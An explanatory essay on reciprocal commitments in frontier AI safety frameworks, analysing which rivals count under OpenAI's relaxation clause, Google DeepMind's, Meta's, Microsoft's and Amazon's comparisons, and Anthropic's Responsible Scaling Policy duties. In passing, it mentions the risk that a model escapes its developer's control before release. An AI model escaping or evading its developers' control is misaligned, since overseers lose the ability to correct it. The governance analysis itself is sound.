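# Which rivals count in reciprocal AI safety commitments

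## What a reciprocal safety commitment is and who the rivals are

In AI safety, a reciprocal commitment is a promise about precautions whose content depends on what other developers do. In a hypothetical case, company A sells access to a model that could help a user build a biological weapon, and A has promised to run a filter that blocks such requests. The filter costs money and sometimes turns away honest biologists. Company B then releases an equally capable model with no filter. A's policy lets it drop its filter once a rival has done this, so A must decide whether B is a rival. B clearly is one if it has offices nearby and sells to the same customers. But B could be a Chinese company under another government, or a small team that has put its model online for anyone to download, and A's policy may not cover either. The rivals whose conduct counts are called the commitment's reference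 class.

Promises like A's appear in company safety frameworks, which are published policies on how developers will test their most capable models for severe dangers and respond to the results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adopted the first in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own, and four more joined later. Twelve companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous abilities.

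Much of a framework consists of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated level of capability, such as being able to guide a novice through making a known pathogen, the company must have stated safeguards in place before release. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model. They include misuse filters like A's, protection of the model's weights (the trained numbers that make it up) against theft, monitoring, and tests of alignment (whether the model pursues the aims its developers intended). For example, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company, which makes ChatGPT, has trained its frontier models without live internet access since an incident in July 2026.

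The frameworks began as voluntary documents, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes two legal regimes that now refer to them. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. In Europe, a developer can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice that calls for a framework. Stelling and colleagues add that the Californian law leaves unclear what counts as a violation. A reciprocal clause makes violations harder to establish, because a company that lowers a safeguard under a clause of its own framework can argue that it has followed the framework. Whether the company committed a violation might then depend on whether the developer it was responding to counts as a rival.

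### Two forms and five elements

Many if-then rules depend only on the company's own model. But *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that by October 2025, at least six of thirteen published frameworks also compared the company's risk with its competitors', explicitly or by implication. Commitments that depend on rivals take two main forms.

A relaxation clause lets a developer lower its safeguards because a rival has weaker ones: "We may switch off our filter if a rival releases an equally capable model without one." A matching duty requires a developer to be as careful as its rivals, but only if those rivals are careful: "If all our rivals are careful, we will delay our next model until it is as safe as theirs."

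Both exist in practice. OpenAI adopted a relaxation clause in April 2025, which is summarised in its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The clause may change or be dropped, since OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the whole framework, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a matching duty.

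If a rival is careless, A loses an existing safeguard under a relaxation clause. Under a matching duty, A never takes on the extra obligation but keeps whatever safeguards the rest of its policy requires. In both cases, A's floor is the lowest level of safeguards that its own policy still requires.

Any reciprocal commitment, of either form, breaks down into five elements. The table fills them in for A.

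| Element | What it fixes | A's relaxation clause | A's matching duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | What A must do, or may stop doing | A may switch off its filter | A must delay its next model until its safeguards equal its rivals' |
| Trigger | The conduct that sets the clause in motion | Release of an equally capable model without a filter | Rivals keep the risk of catastrophe low |
| Reference class | Whose conduct counts | For example, American frontier developers | For example, everyone with a highly capable model |
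| Combining rule | How many of them must behave in this way | Any one | All |
| Evidence | How sure A must be | A has tested the rival's model | A has strong evidence about every rival |

How far A may weaken its safeguards depends on the wording of the duty. If the clause has no lower limit, A may drop the filter entirely. OpenAI has promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's even after an adjustment. That is better than no limit, but if the rival has no safeguards at all, a very weak filter would satisfy the promise.

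A developer can narrow its reference class with a capability filter, a condition that a rival counts only if its models reach, or will soon reach, a stated level of capability. Under Anthropic's matching duty, for example, only competitors that have built, or will soon build, a "highly capable" model count. Without such a filter, a student's small, unguarded model could count as a rival's lapse. Whether a rival passes the filter can depend on its lag, the time by which a developer's or group's best model trails the leading model in capability. A developer nine months behind the leader would count if "soon" means within a year, but not if it means within six months.

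The combining rule matters once there is more than one rival. Suppose A's class of rivals contains five developers, four of which run a filter and one of which doesn't. A relaxation clause applies if it requires only one rival to be careless, but not if it requires most or all of them to be. A matching duty depends on how many rivals are careful, so it applies if it requires most of them to be careful, but not if it requires all five.

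Outsiders most easily overlook the element of evidence. A can see that B's model answers a dangerous question, but it cannot easily see everything B does internally. Williams and colleagues note that companies keep some safeguards confidential and that a model's behaviour may not reveal all of them. If the standard of proof is demanding, doubt about B therefore keeps A's filter on under a relaxation clause, but prevents a matching duty from ever taking effect.

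### Absolute risk, marginal risk and the baseline

As Williams and colleagues set out, Anthropic (in its May 2025 policy) and OpenAI gave similar reasons why a rival's conduct should change what a company owes the public. They argued that a company adds little to the danger by removing a safeguard if a rival's equally dangerous model is already available without it. This argument depends on a difference between two measures of risk.

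Absolute risk is the whole risk that a model poses, whatever other models exist. Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to a stated baseline, the state of the world used for comparison. Suppose an attacker using A's model without its filter has a 3% chance of building a working weapon, which is the absolute risk. The same attacker would have a 1% chance with only textbooks and a search engine, so A's model adds 2 percentage points to a baseline without modern AI. The attacker would have a 2.9% chance with B's unfiltered model, so A's model adds 0.1 percentage points to a baseline that includes B's model.

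The smaller figure depends on two assumptions, that attackers know about B's model and that they can easily switch to it. Williams and colleagues question both. They also point out that accidents, such as harmful health advice, become more common as more people use an unsafe model, so A's carelessness still does harm even if B is careless too.

Developers have not settled on one baseline. OpenAI's threshold for dangerous biological help, in the text that METR reproduces, compares a novice who has the model with a novice who has the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Those baselines are fixed, but one made up of rivals' current models changes with each new release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each model can then look safe by itself while the total risk grows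 until it is unacceptable.

A commenter on the forum post *Marginal risk is BS* gave an admittedly oversimplified example in which several developers try to build superintelligent AI and any of them may cause a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 86.4% with two developers and 89.28% with three, so the third adds only 2.88 percentage points. But any of the three could be counted as the third, so each could claim that small number by treating the other two as given.

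Comparing a new system with existing products doesn't have to lower standards. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. That principle sets the comparison at good practice, whereas a relaxation clause that any one careless rival can trigger sets it at the worst practice in the reference class, so it matters a great deal which rivals are in that class. A's marginal risk is 0.1 points if A counts B, but 2 points if A leaves B out and nobody else has released such a model.

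### Three candidate classes

An American company such as A could count only domestic frontier labs as rivals, add foreign developers, or count anyone who releases open weights.

A frontier developer is a company that trains models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. Laws, company policies and researchers define that level differently. Stelling and colleagues counted Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta as frontier developers because those five led in capability at the time of writing. They remain the main members of the domestic class in late 2026. Amazon, Microsoft and NVIDIA are also American companies that build models and have published frameworks, but they are not among the five.

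Which rivals count as foreign depends on where a developer is based. For a developer in Hangzhou, OpenAI is a foreign rival. For one in the United States, foreign rivals are mostly Chinese, and the leading names are DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI and Xiaomi. Others include Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, Naver in South Korea and G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that Chinese models generally trail American ones by six to 12 months (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

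The remaining class is defined by how a company releases its models, regardless of nationality. A closed model runs on computers that its developer controls, and customers reach it through an app or a programming interface, so the developer can filter requests, watch for abuse and withdraw the model. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, then run it, alter it and remove its safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) gives DeepSeek's R1 model as an example of how further training by users can weaken a model's protections. The difference affects how long A can use B's lack of a filter as an excuse for dropping its own. B can remove that excuse by adding a filter to a closed model next month, but if B has published the weights, copies without a filter stay in circulation whatever B does later.

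The table shows the main developers by home country and by how they release their models. The last column shows whether the company was among the twelve that METR listed in December 2025 as having a published framework.

| Developer | Home | Weights | On METR's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | Closed | Yes |
| OpenAI | United States | Leading models closed, some smaller ones open | Yes |
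| Google DeepMind | Britain, American-owned | Leading models closed, some smaller ones open | Yes |
| xAI | United States | Leading models closed, some older ones open | Yes |
| Meta | United States | Some open, some closed | Yes |
| DeepSeek | China | Open | No |
| Alibaba | China | Many open, some closed | No |
| Moonshot AI, Zhipu AI, Xiaomi | China | Leading models open | No |
| Mistral | France | Some open, some closed | No |

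The classes overlap. DeepSeek is a foreign developer that releases open weights, so a company that excludes foreign developers but counts open-weight ones still counts DeepSeek. Meta is a domestic frontier lab that belongs in the open-weight class for only some of its models. Mistral is foreign but not Chinese, and it also releases only some of its models with open weights. Even OpenAI and Google would enter an open-weight class because of their smaller models, unless a capability filter excluded them. It may make more sense to sort models than companies, but a promise about future conduct has to name someone responsible for that conduct.

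Some foreign developers have safety policies. Naver, G42 and Cohere are all on METR's list, and Williams and colleagues count a Chinese institution, Shanghai AI Lab, among their thirteen. DeepSeek appears in neither survey. It may take precautions that it has never published, but a rival looking in either survey for a DeepSeek framework to compare with its own would not have found one. If A's commitment counts every developer with a comparable model, and one of those developers has promised nothing, does that developer set the minimum standard for A and every other firm with a similar commitment?

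## How company safety frameworks name the rivals that matter

A developer that has promised nothing may be able to lower another company's standards, depending first on how that company worded its framework. Williams and colleagues named six companies that compare their risk with their competitors': OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic, whose policy the next section covers. Of the first five, only OpenAI has a clause that expressly allows a single rival developer to trigger it. Google DeepMind refers to the whole field and to other public models. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon name no rival and compare a model with whatever people can already use.

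The table lists the clauses, along with an older promise from OpenAI's 2018 Charter. The wording for Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon dates from 2025. Williams and colleagues collected it that October, and the companies may have revised it since.

| Text | Who counts | Is one enough? | Capability required | What the developer may or must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, relaxation clause (April 2025) | "Another frontier AI model developer" | Yes | High or Critical on OpenAI's own scale | May lower the safeguards it requires in the same area of risk, on conditions |
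| OpenAI, baseline review (April 2025) | Anyone else who has deployed such a model | Not stated | Past one of OpenAI's thresholds | Weighs the existing risk when judging whether its own safeguards are enough |
| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | Organisations "across the field" | Not stated | Not stated | May decline to adopt its own protocols |
| Google DeepMind, security levels (September 2025) | Developers of "other publicly available models" with weaker security | Not stated | Roughly equal to Google DeepMind's model | May adjust how strongly it protects its weights |
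| Meta (February 2025) | Any source that makes Meta's model unnecessary for an attack | Yes, by implication | Enough to carry out the attack | Does not rate its own model critical |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | Makers of available tools, including open-weight models | Not stated | None set | May rate its own model as less dangerous |
| Amazon (February 2025) | Makers of "existing tools" | Not stated | None set | May find that its own model is below the threshold |
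| OpenAI, Charter (2018) | A "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" | Yes | Close to building AGI | Must stop competing and help |

### OpenAI's relaxation clause

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI rates its models in three areas of danger: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model with High capability significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended computer systems. A model with Critical capability creates a new kind of risk, for example by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and to apply safeguards to a Critical model even while developing it.

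The relaxation clause covers cases where another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. It sets no condition on the developer's country or how it releases its models, so DeepSeek could trigger it if OpenAI regarded it as a frontier developer. The clause does not define "frontier". Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that OpenAI had just released its GPT-4.1 model without a safety report because OpenAI said it was not a frontier model. If OpenAI can decide that about its own new model, it has similar freedom to decide which rivals count as frontier developers.

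The capability filter is less open to interpretation because OpenAI has published definitions of High and Critical capability. These levels are fixed, so a rival can pass the filter even if it trails OpenAI by a year. As models improve, more developers will be able to trigger the clause.

The filter also has a gap. The clause lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards "in that capability area", which means a whole area such as cybersecurity, not just the level the rival has reached. Read literally, the clause could let OpenAI weaken the safeguards on a Critical model because a rival has a High model without safeguards, provided the further conditions were met.

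In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a rival need only "develop" the dangerous system to count. The announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only a rival that "releases" one. The difference matters for misuse because attackers can't use an unreleased model unless they steal it. It matters less for the danger that a model escapes its developer's control, which can arise before release.

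Once a rival has met this description, OpenAI "could adjust" its safeguards. That is a permission, which OpenAI may decline to use, and it comes with four conditions:

- OpenAI must "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done. The clause sets no standard of proof and gives no outside body a part in the decision. (A later section deals with how such confirmation might work.)
- OpenAI must judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic cost runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. A weaker filter that led to $10 billion of computer crime would therefore not breach this condition, although OpenAI notes that its other safety measures also address smaller harms.
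- OpenAI must publicly acknowledge the adjustment. The clause gives no deadline and does not require OpenAI to name the rival.
- OpenAI must keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim.

In the last condition, "the other AI developer" is the one whose lapse triggered the clause. Suppose OpenAI has five rivals with High models, four with strong filters and one with a weak filter. OpenAI would have to keep its safeguards ahead of only the weak rival's, however strong the other four rivals' safeguards were. The clause also does not require OpenAI to restore its old safeguards if the weak rival later improves.

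OpenAI makes all these judgements internally. A group of its leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process.

Rivals also matter when the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are good enough, because the group considers, among other things, "the baseline risk from other deployments". It reviews other organisations' deployments of models past OpenAI's thresholds, along with any public evidence about those models' safeguards. This covers more developers than the relaxation clause, because the developer need not be a frontier one. The framework doesn't specify whether the review should lead to more caution or less, and a high baseline risk could justify either. But if the group decided that a weaker safeguard was sufficient because similar models were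 already in use, none of the four conditions, including the duty to tell the public, would expressly apply.

### Criticism of the clause

Goldman and Kahn collected reactions the day after OpenAI published the framework. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to human survival, told them that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". He accused AI companies of racing to build systems that nobody could control, even though they admitted the risks. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, also saw the clause as a warning of a race to the bottom, and said competitive pressure governed the company's decisions.

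The article contains no reply from OpenAI, but the framework contains a partial one. In it, OpenAI says it would stay more protective than the rival to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety." Goldman and Kahn quoted OpenAI's statement that it might adjust its requirements, but not the conditions that follow it, and neither critic discussed those conditions in the remarks quoted in the article.

The conditions weaken the charge but don't fully answer it. OpenAI's text does not allow it to simply copy a careless rival. But outsiders could easily check only whether OpenAI had announced a change. For the other conditions, they would depend on OpenAI's own assessment and whatever information it chose to share.

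### Whether the clause is still in force

According to The Free Press Journal, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first set out in the document, much of which dates from 2023. The safeguards have also become computationally demanding. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. A company that takes on that much overhead for a safeguard while a rival takes on none has more reason to want a relaxation clause than it had in 2025.

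OpenAI appears not to have published a replacement for the framework by 1 December 2026, and it still uses the old scale. In the 2025 version, the company expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced on 1 September 2026, two weeks after news of the rewrite, that its Astra model had reached Critical in cybersecurity, and the post linked to the framework of April 2025. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework still in preparation that would codify the use of safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a system is safe enough. In November the company rated another model Critical, as CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported. The relaxation clause therefore seems to remain in force, with its future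 undecided.

A second document limits how OpenAI could use the relaxation clause. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it presents as its framework under California's SB 53 and as a public summary of the framework that the European Code of Practice calls for. The chapters on assessing and reducing risk contain no such clause, and they bar OpenAI from deploying a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds further safeguards.

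The new document also covers much smaller disasters, including a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. OpenAI could therefore make the finding that the relaxation clause requires, that dropping a filter would not raise the risk of thousands of deaths, and still need the filter under the document it offers to regulators. The two texts could conflict, because OpenAI (2026) still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach when it published the new document.

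### Google DeepMind's two versions

Google DeepMind did not mention competitors in its first framework, from May 2024. In its second, from February 2025, it wrote that its "adoption of the protocols" might depend on whether organisations across the field adopted similar ones. This resembled a matching duty because it tied Google DeepMind's precautions to those of others, but it was much looser. Google DeepMind did not specify which organisations counted or how many had to act, so it could have treated a single holdout as a reason to set its protocols aside or ignored it.

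Google DeepMind removed that sentence in September 2025. In the new version, it argued that some precautions lose much of their value to society unless all developers of highly capable models take them, and that adopting them would reduce the risk effectively "only if all relevant organisations provide similar levels of protection". The combining rule is clearly "all". The reference class is less clear, but it is presumably every organisation with frontier models that reach critical capabilities, wherever it is based, since the passage concerns those models. Google DeepMind states that its precautions would achieve less if others refused to take them, but does not say whether it would then keep them.

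A separate passage does allow Google DeepMind to lower a safeguard. It may adjust the security levels it recommends for its model weights if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of "other publicly available models that have weaker security applied". A thief would gain little by breaking into Google DeepMind if an equally capable model were easier to get elsewhere.

The strength of the argument depends on what "publicly available" means. If it means that anyone can download the weights, the reference class consists of developers of open-weight models, and the argument is strong because a thief could download a model instead of stealing one. But the phrase could also describe a closed model that the public uses through an app and whose developer guards the weights badly. A thief would still have to steal those weights, and that developer could improve its security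 before he does.

This provision is narrower than OpenAI's in that it covers only the protection of weights, not misuse filters. That limit may fit European rules better. Williams and colleagues think the Code of Practice permits a company to compare itself with open models when it assesses security risks, but they find it less clear whether the company may do so for other safety risks. Google DeepMind's provision is looser in other ways, because it does not require the company to stay more protective than the rival or to announce the change. The company may also adjust security, whatever its rivals are doing, if it judges that the benefits of releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks.

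### Comparisons with whatever is available

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon consider other developers at an earlier stage than OpenAI does. OpenAI first determines that its model is dangerous, then considers whether a rival's conduct justifies weaker safeguards. In the other three frameworks, the comparison with other developers helps decide whether the model counts as dangerous. If it doesn't, the stricter safeguards never apply, so the public doesn't see the company remove any.

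Meta's test is the most demanding. The company asks whether its model would "uniquely enable" one of several catastrophic scenarios, and it rates a model critical only if the scenario would not occur "without this particular model". Suppose Meta and company B each have a model that could guide the same attack, and attackers can use either. The attack could happen without Meta's model, so that model is not critical. If B applied the same test, its model would not be critical either, even though attackers need at least one of the two. The test sets no conditions on where B is based, whether it is a frontier developer or how it releases its models. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

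Meta's decisions could also affect companies whose frameworks have other clauses. For models below the critical threshold, Meta weighs benefits as well as risks when it decides how to release them, so it may release some with lighter safeguards. Another company could then cite Meta's model as a reason to lower its own safeguards.

Microsoft uses a softer comparison. When it decides whether a model has a dangerous capability, and at what level, it considers how much the model adds to "currently available tools and information", including open-weight models. It is the only one of the five to mention open-weight models in its comparison, so a Chinese developer that publishes its weights clearly counts. But Microsoft only "considers" what the model adds, alongside test results and other factors, and does not commit to any particular response. Because the comparison is with "currently" available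 tools, each strong new open-weight model also raises the baseline.

Amazon asks whether a model gives material help beyond "other publicly available research or existing tools, such as internet search". It applies this test to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and to offensive cyber operations. Whether rivals' models count depends on what "tools" covers. The example of internet search suggests a comparison with a world without modern AI, which would exclude every competitor. But a rival's chatbot is also an existing tool in the ordinary sense, and Williams and colleagues think the phrase might include other models. A fixed date, like the one in OpenAI's biological threshold, would remove the ambiguity.

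The other seven organisations with frameworks in October 2025 included xAI and Shanghai AI Lab. Williams and colleagues do not list either among the companies that compare themselves with competitors. But they wrote that "at least six" of the thirteen did so, so some of the others may make the comparison in vaguer terms.

### The promise in OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI's first published promise about rivals worked in the opposite direction. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage work on AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI with abilities comparable to a person's across most fields) might become a race with no time for precautions. It therefore promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", and OpenAI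 would settle the details by agreement in each case.

One rival was enough to trigger this promise too, but it had to be a careful one. OpenAI would not have owed help to a careless project in the same position, and that project's progress would not have given OpenAI permission to lower its own safeguards. Unlike a matching duty that applies only when every rival is careful, the promise would still have bound OpenAI if some third company was reckless. Its weakness was that OpenAI would have had to declare a competitor both close to success and safety-conscious at the moment when it had the most to lose by doing so.

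The promise has faded, though OpenAI has not clearly withdrawn it. The Charter was still on the company's website in June 2026. Two months earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had published new principles that Euronews (2026) noted did not mention stepping aside. Altman wrote that OpenAI might at times need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve safety problems before going further, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*. His statement sets no trigger for this cooperation and no duty to stop competing. In its June policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said the new principles guide its work.

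OpenAI's most recent proposal covers all developers. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligent AI becomes relative to people. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, developers would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind others. Altman and Brockman acknowledged that OpenAI's pause in training and evaluation in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

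They also suggested a shared measure of capability, based partly on perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. This could make it easier to decide which developers have reached the level at which their conduct counts. If developers accepted the standards, a careless rival would be breaking a shared rule. OpenAI has so far only proposed them, and its relaxation clause of April 2025 does not depend on anyone accepting them.

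## Anthropic's commitments that depend on its competitors

Anthropic has used both forms of reciprocal commitment. From September 2023 until February 2026, its Responsible Scaling Policy contained a clause for loosening its safeguards. Version 3.0 replaced that clause with duties that depend mostly on competitors being either far behind or careful. The policy also changed which rivals count, from "a clearly bad actor" to any actor at the frontier, and then to "competitors".

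### From a rogue state to any frontier developer

In the first version of the policy, Anthropic (2023) promised to pause training whenever its models' abilities outran the safeguards it had ready. It made one exception, for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic might loosen its restrictions substantially if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was advancing so recklessly that an imminent global catastrophe was likely, and if AI could help to stop it. It would do so only in consultation with governments and would explain its reasons publicly as far as it could.

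An ordinary competitor would almost never have met that description. Anthropic would also have loosened its restrictions because it needed a powerful model for defence, not because of the marginal-risk argument that OpenAI made in 2025. A footnote in Anthropic's 2023 policy rejected that kind of argument. It excluded other companies' language models from the baseline for judging Anthropic's own, and said that a catastrophic risk from someone else's model would not make the same risk from Anthropic's acceptable.

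A year later, Anthropic accepted the argument. The second version of its policy, from October 2024, broadened the exception, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI. In the March 2025 text, Anthropic said it might lower its own required safeguards if "another actor in the frontier AI ecosystem" passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own share of the added risk would then be small.

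This relaxation clause had a wide reference class. An "actor" could be a company, a government or a group that publishes model weights, in any country, and one was enough to trigger the clause. The clause obliged Anthropic to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate. OpenAI's later clause has no duty to lobby for regulation, but it requires OpenAI to stay more protective than the rival, which Anthropic's clause did not require of Anthropic.

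To decide whether a model had reached the threshold for biological and similar weapons, Anthropic still compared it with a fixed baseline, the online resources of 2023. A rival's new model therefore couldn't make Anthropic's model count as less dangerous, but it could change what Anthropic had to do about the danger.

Williams and Freund explain that before Version 3.0, Anthropic began with demanding safeguards for future models, which it could lower if competitors did not adopt similar ones. It now begins with weaker safeguards for those models and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead. Version 3.0 did not lower any safeguard already in place.

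Under the 2025 clause, doubt about a rival's safeguards therefore gave Anthropic no clear ground for lowering its own, but since February 2026 such doubt can mean that Anthropic does not have to strengthen them.

### The three scenarios

The new commitments are in Appendix A of the policy. Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July 2026, but version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, describes the same three scenarios as version 3.0.

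| Scenario | Evidence required | Competitors that count | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | "Clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop a highly capable model, when Anthropic has one or is about to | All | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
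| Competitors have strong safety measures | "Strong evidence" that every one of them can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Those that have a highly capable model or will soon develop one | Delay until its own highly capable models meet or exceed those competitors' overall level of risk reduction |
| General upleveling | "Strong evidence" that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at comparable or lower cost | Any one | Make a significant effort to match the safeguard, but not necessarily delay |

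When Anthropic is in the lead, the duty begins only if Anthropic has clear evidence, but it ends as soon as Anthropic stops believing that its lead is significant. A rumour that a competitor had caught up could end a delay if Anthropic found it convincing. The duty also requires more of Anthropic than matching a competitor would. Nobody else has a comparable model, so Anthropic has to show that its own is safe.

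When competitors have strong safety measures, Anthropic must match "these competitors". Anthropic does not explain what that means if one of them has better safeguards than the others. This most naturally means matching the best, since matching only the weakest would not meet or exceed the others. Anthropic promises its "best efforts" to assess how careful its competitors are, so an honest mistake about a rival's hidden safeguards would not break the promise.

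The duty to adopt a competitor's better safeguard is easier to trigger because one competitor is enough and its models need not be highly capable. If a small company invented a filter that blocked far more dangerous requests at the same price, Anthropic would have to try to match it. The cost test compares what the two companies pay, so an expensive safeguard can still qualify if the competitor pays just as much. Williams and Freund welcome this duty because it encourages companies to compete on safety, and they urge other developers to copy it. The drawback is that Anthropic may keep releasing models while it tries to catch up.

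### What "highly capable" means

The two duties to delay apply only around a very high level of capability. Version 3.0 defined a highly capable model as one that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that affect international security, such as energy, weapons or AI. For now, Anthropic would test for this ability only in AI research. A model would qualify if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

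Readers found that ambiguous. Doubling the pace of progress is harder than doubling the productivity of each researcher, and Anthropic confirmed in April that it meant the pace of progress. In version 3.4, Anthropic replaced the definition with two tests, either of which is enough:

- The company's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five.
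- AI capabilities are advancing, or Anthropic expects them to advance, at twice both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further.

In Anthropic's example of doubling the pace of progress, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, which together have the effect of a ninefold increase in computing power. Making two years of such progress in one would be an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). The acceleration test would not be met if AI tools did much of the research but the overall pace of progress stayed constant or slowed.

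This capability filter excludes most careless developers. Suppose a rival releases an unguarded model that can help a novice make a known biological weapon but can't automate research. Under the 2025 clause, Anthropic might have cited that release to justify lowering its own safeguards. Version 3 is firmer, because the release has no effect on the duties to delay in Appendix A, and Anthropic separately promises to maintain its existing protections against such weapons whatever other companies do. Those protections include filters on requests, controls on who may bypass them, and security for the model's weights.

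The filter also applies to Anthropic's own models, so the duties don't begin until Anthropic has a highly capable model or is about to have one. Before then, Anthropic has no duty to delay because of a rival's safeguards, however strong they are.

The filter would be hard to apply to a competitor. Anthropic wrote the replacement test with its own models and staff in mind. To apply it to another company, Anthropic would have to judge whether that company's model, which it may be using only internally, could replace a whole research workforce. The acceleration test measures the pace of progress, so it may not show which developer's model is responsible.

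### Who is a competitor, and how soon is "soon"?

Anthropic does not define "competitor". The word doesn't exclude developers by nationality or by how they release their models, so a foreign company or one that publishes its weights could count. It is less clear whether a government laboratory would. The 2023 policy's clearest example of a dangerous actor was a rogue state, but a state that builds a model for its own use doesn't sell anything in competition with Anthropic. Elsewhere in the appendix, Anthropic refers to "other relevant AI developers" without explaining which developers are relevant. That phrase would cover a government laboratory more naturally than "competitor" does.

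Anthropic also does not specify how soon a competitor must be expected to develop a highly capable model. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, makes judgement calls about how to interpret it. Anthropic could therefore decide what both words mean after it knew which reading would require a delay.

### The gap between the scenarios

Suppose Anthropic is about to finish a highly capable model, and four competitors will soon have one too. Three of them can show convincingly that their models are safe, but the fourth can't. Anthropic does not have to delay as the leader, because it has close competitors. It does not have to delay to match them either, because it lacks strong evidence that all four are careful. The fourth competitor is enough to release Anthropic from both duties to delay, even if the other three are more careful than Anthropic.

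The fourth competitor may have excellent safeguards that it keeps secret, or it may be careful but unable to prove that its methods work. Anthropic also might not know whether a fourth competitor is close. Unless Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody is close or strong evidence that everyone who is close is careful, neither duty clearly applies. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in, and plans to use its best judgement.

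How often the gap occurs depends on the meaning of "soon". In a simpler case, Anthropic is about to finish a highly capable model, and its only competitor will finish one in six months. Anthropic knows this timetable and can't yet argue strongly that its own model is safe. The table shows what Anthropic would be committed to do if it used the same period to define "soon" and to decide whether its lead was significant.

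| Meaning of "soon" | The competitor cannot show that it is safe | The competitor can show that it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| Within 3 months | Anthropic must delay, but for no more than about 3 months | Anthropic must delay until it has a strong argument or, after 3 months, until it matches the competitor |
| Within 12 months | Anthropic has no duty to delay | Anthropic must delay until it matches the competitor |

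If "soon" means three months, the competitor, six months behind, is too far back to count, and Anthropic must delay as the leader. But the competitor keeps working, and after three months it is only three months from finishing. It now counts, and Anthropic's lead is no longer significant, so Anthropic may proceed if the competitor still can't show that it is safe. The longest Anthropic can be required to delay is its lead minus the period that counts as "soon", in this case six months minus three.

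If "soon" means 12 months, a competitor six months behind counts from the start. Subtracting 12 months from six gives a negative number, so if the competitor is careless, Anthropic has no duty to delay. Under the other reading, it would have to delay for up to three months. If the competitor is careful, Anthropic has a duty to delay under both readings.

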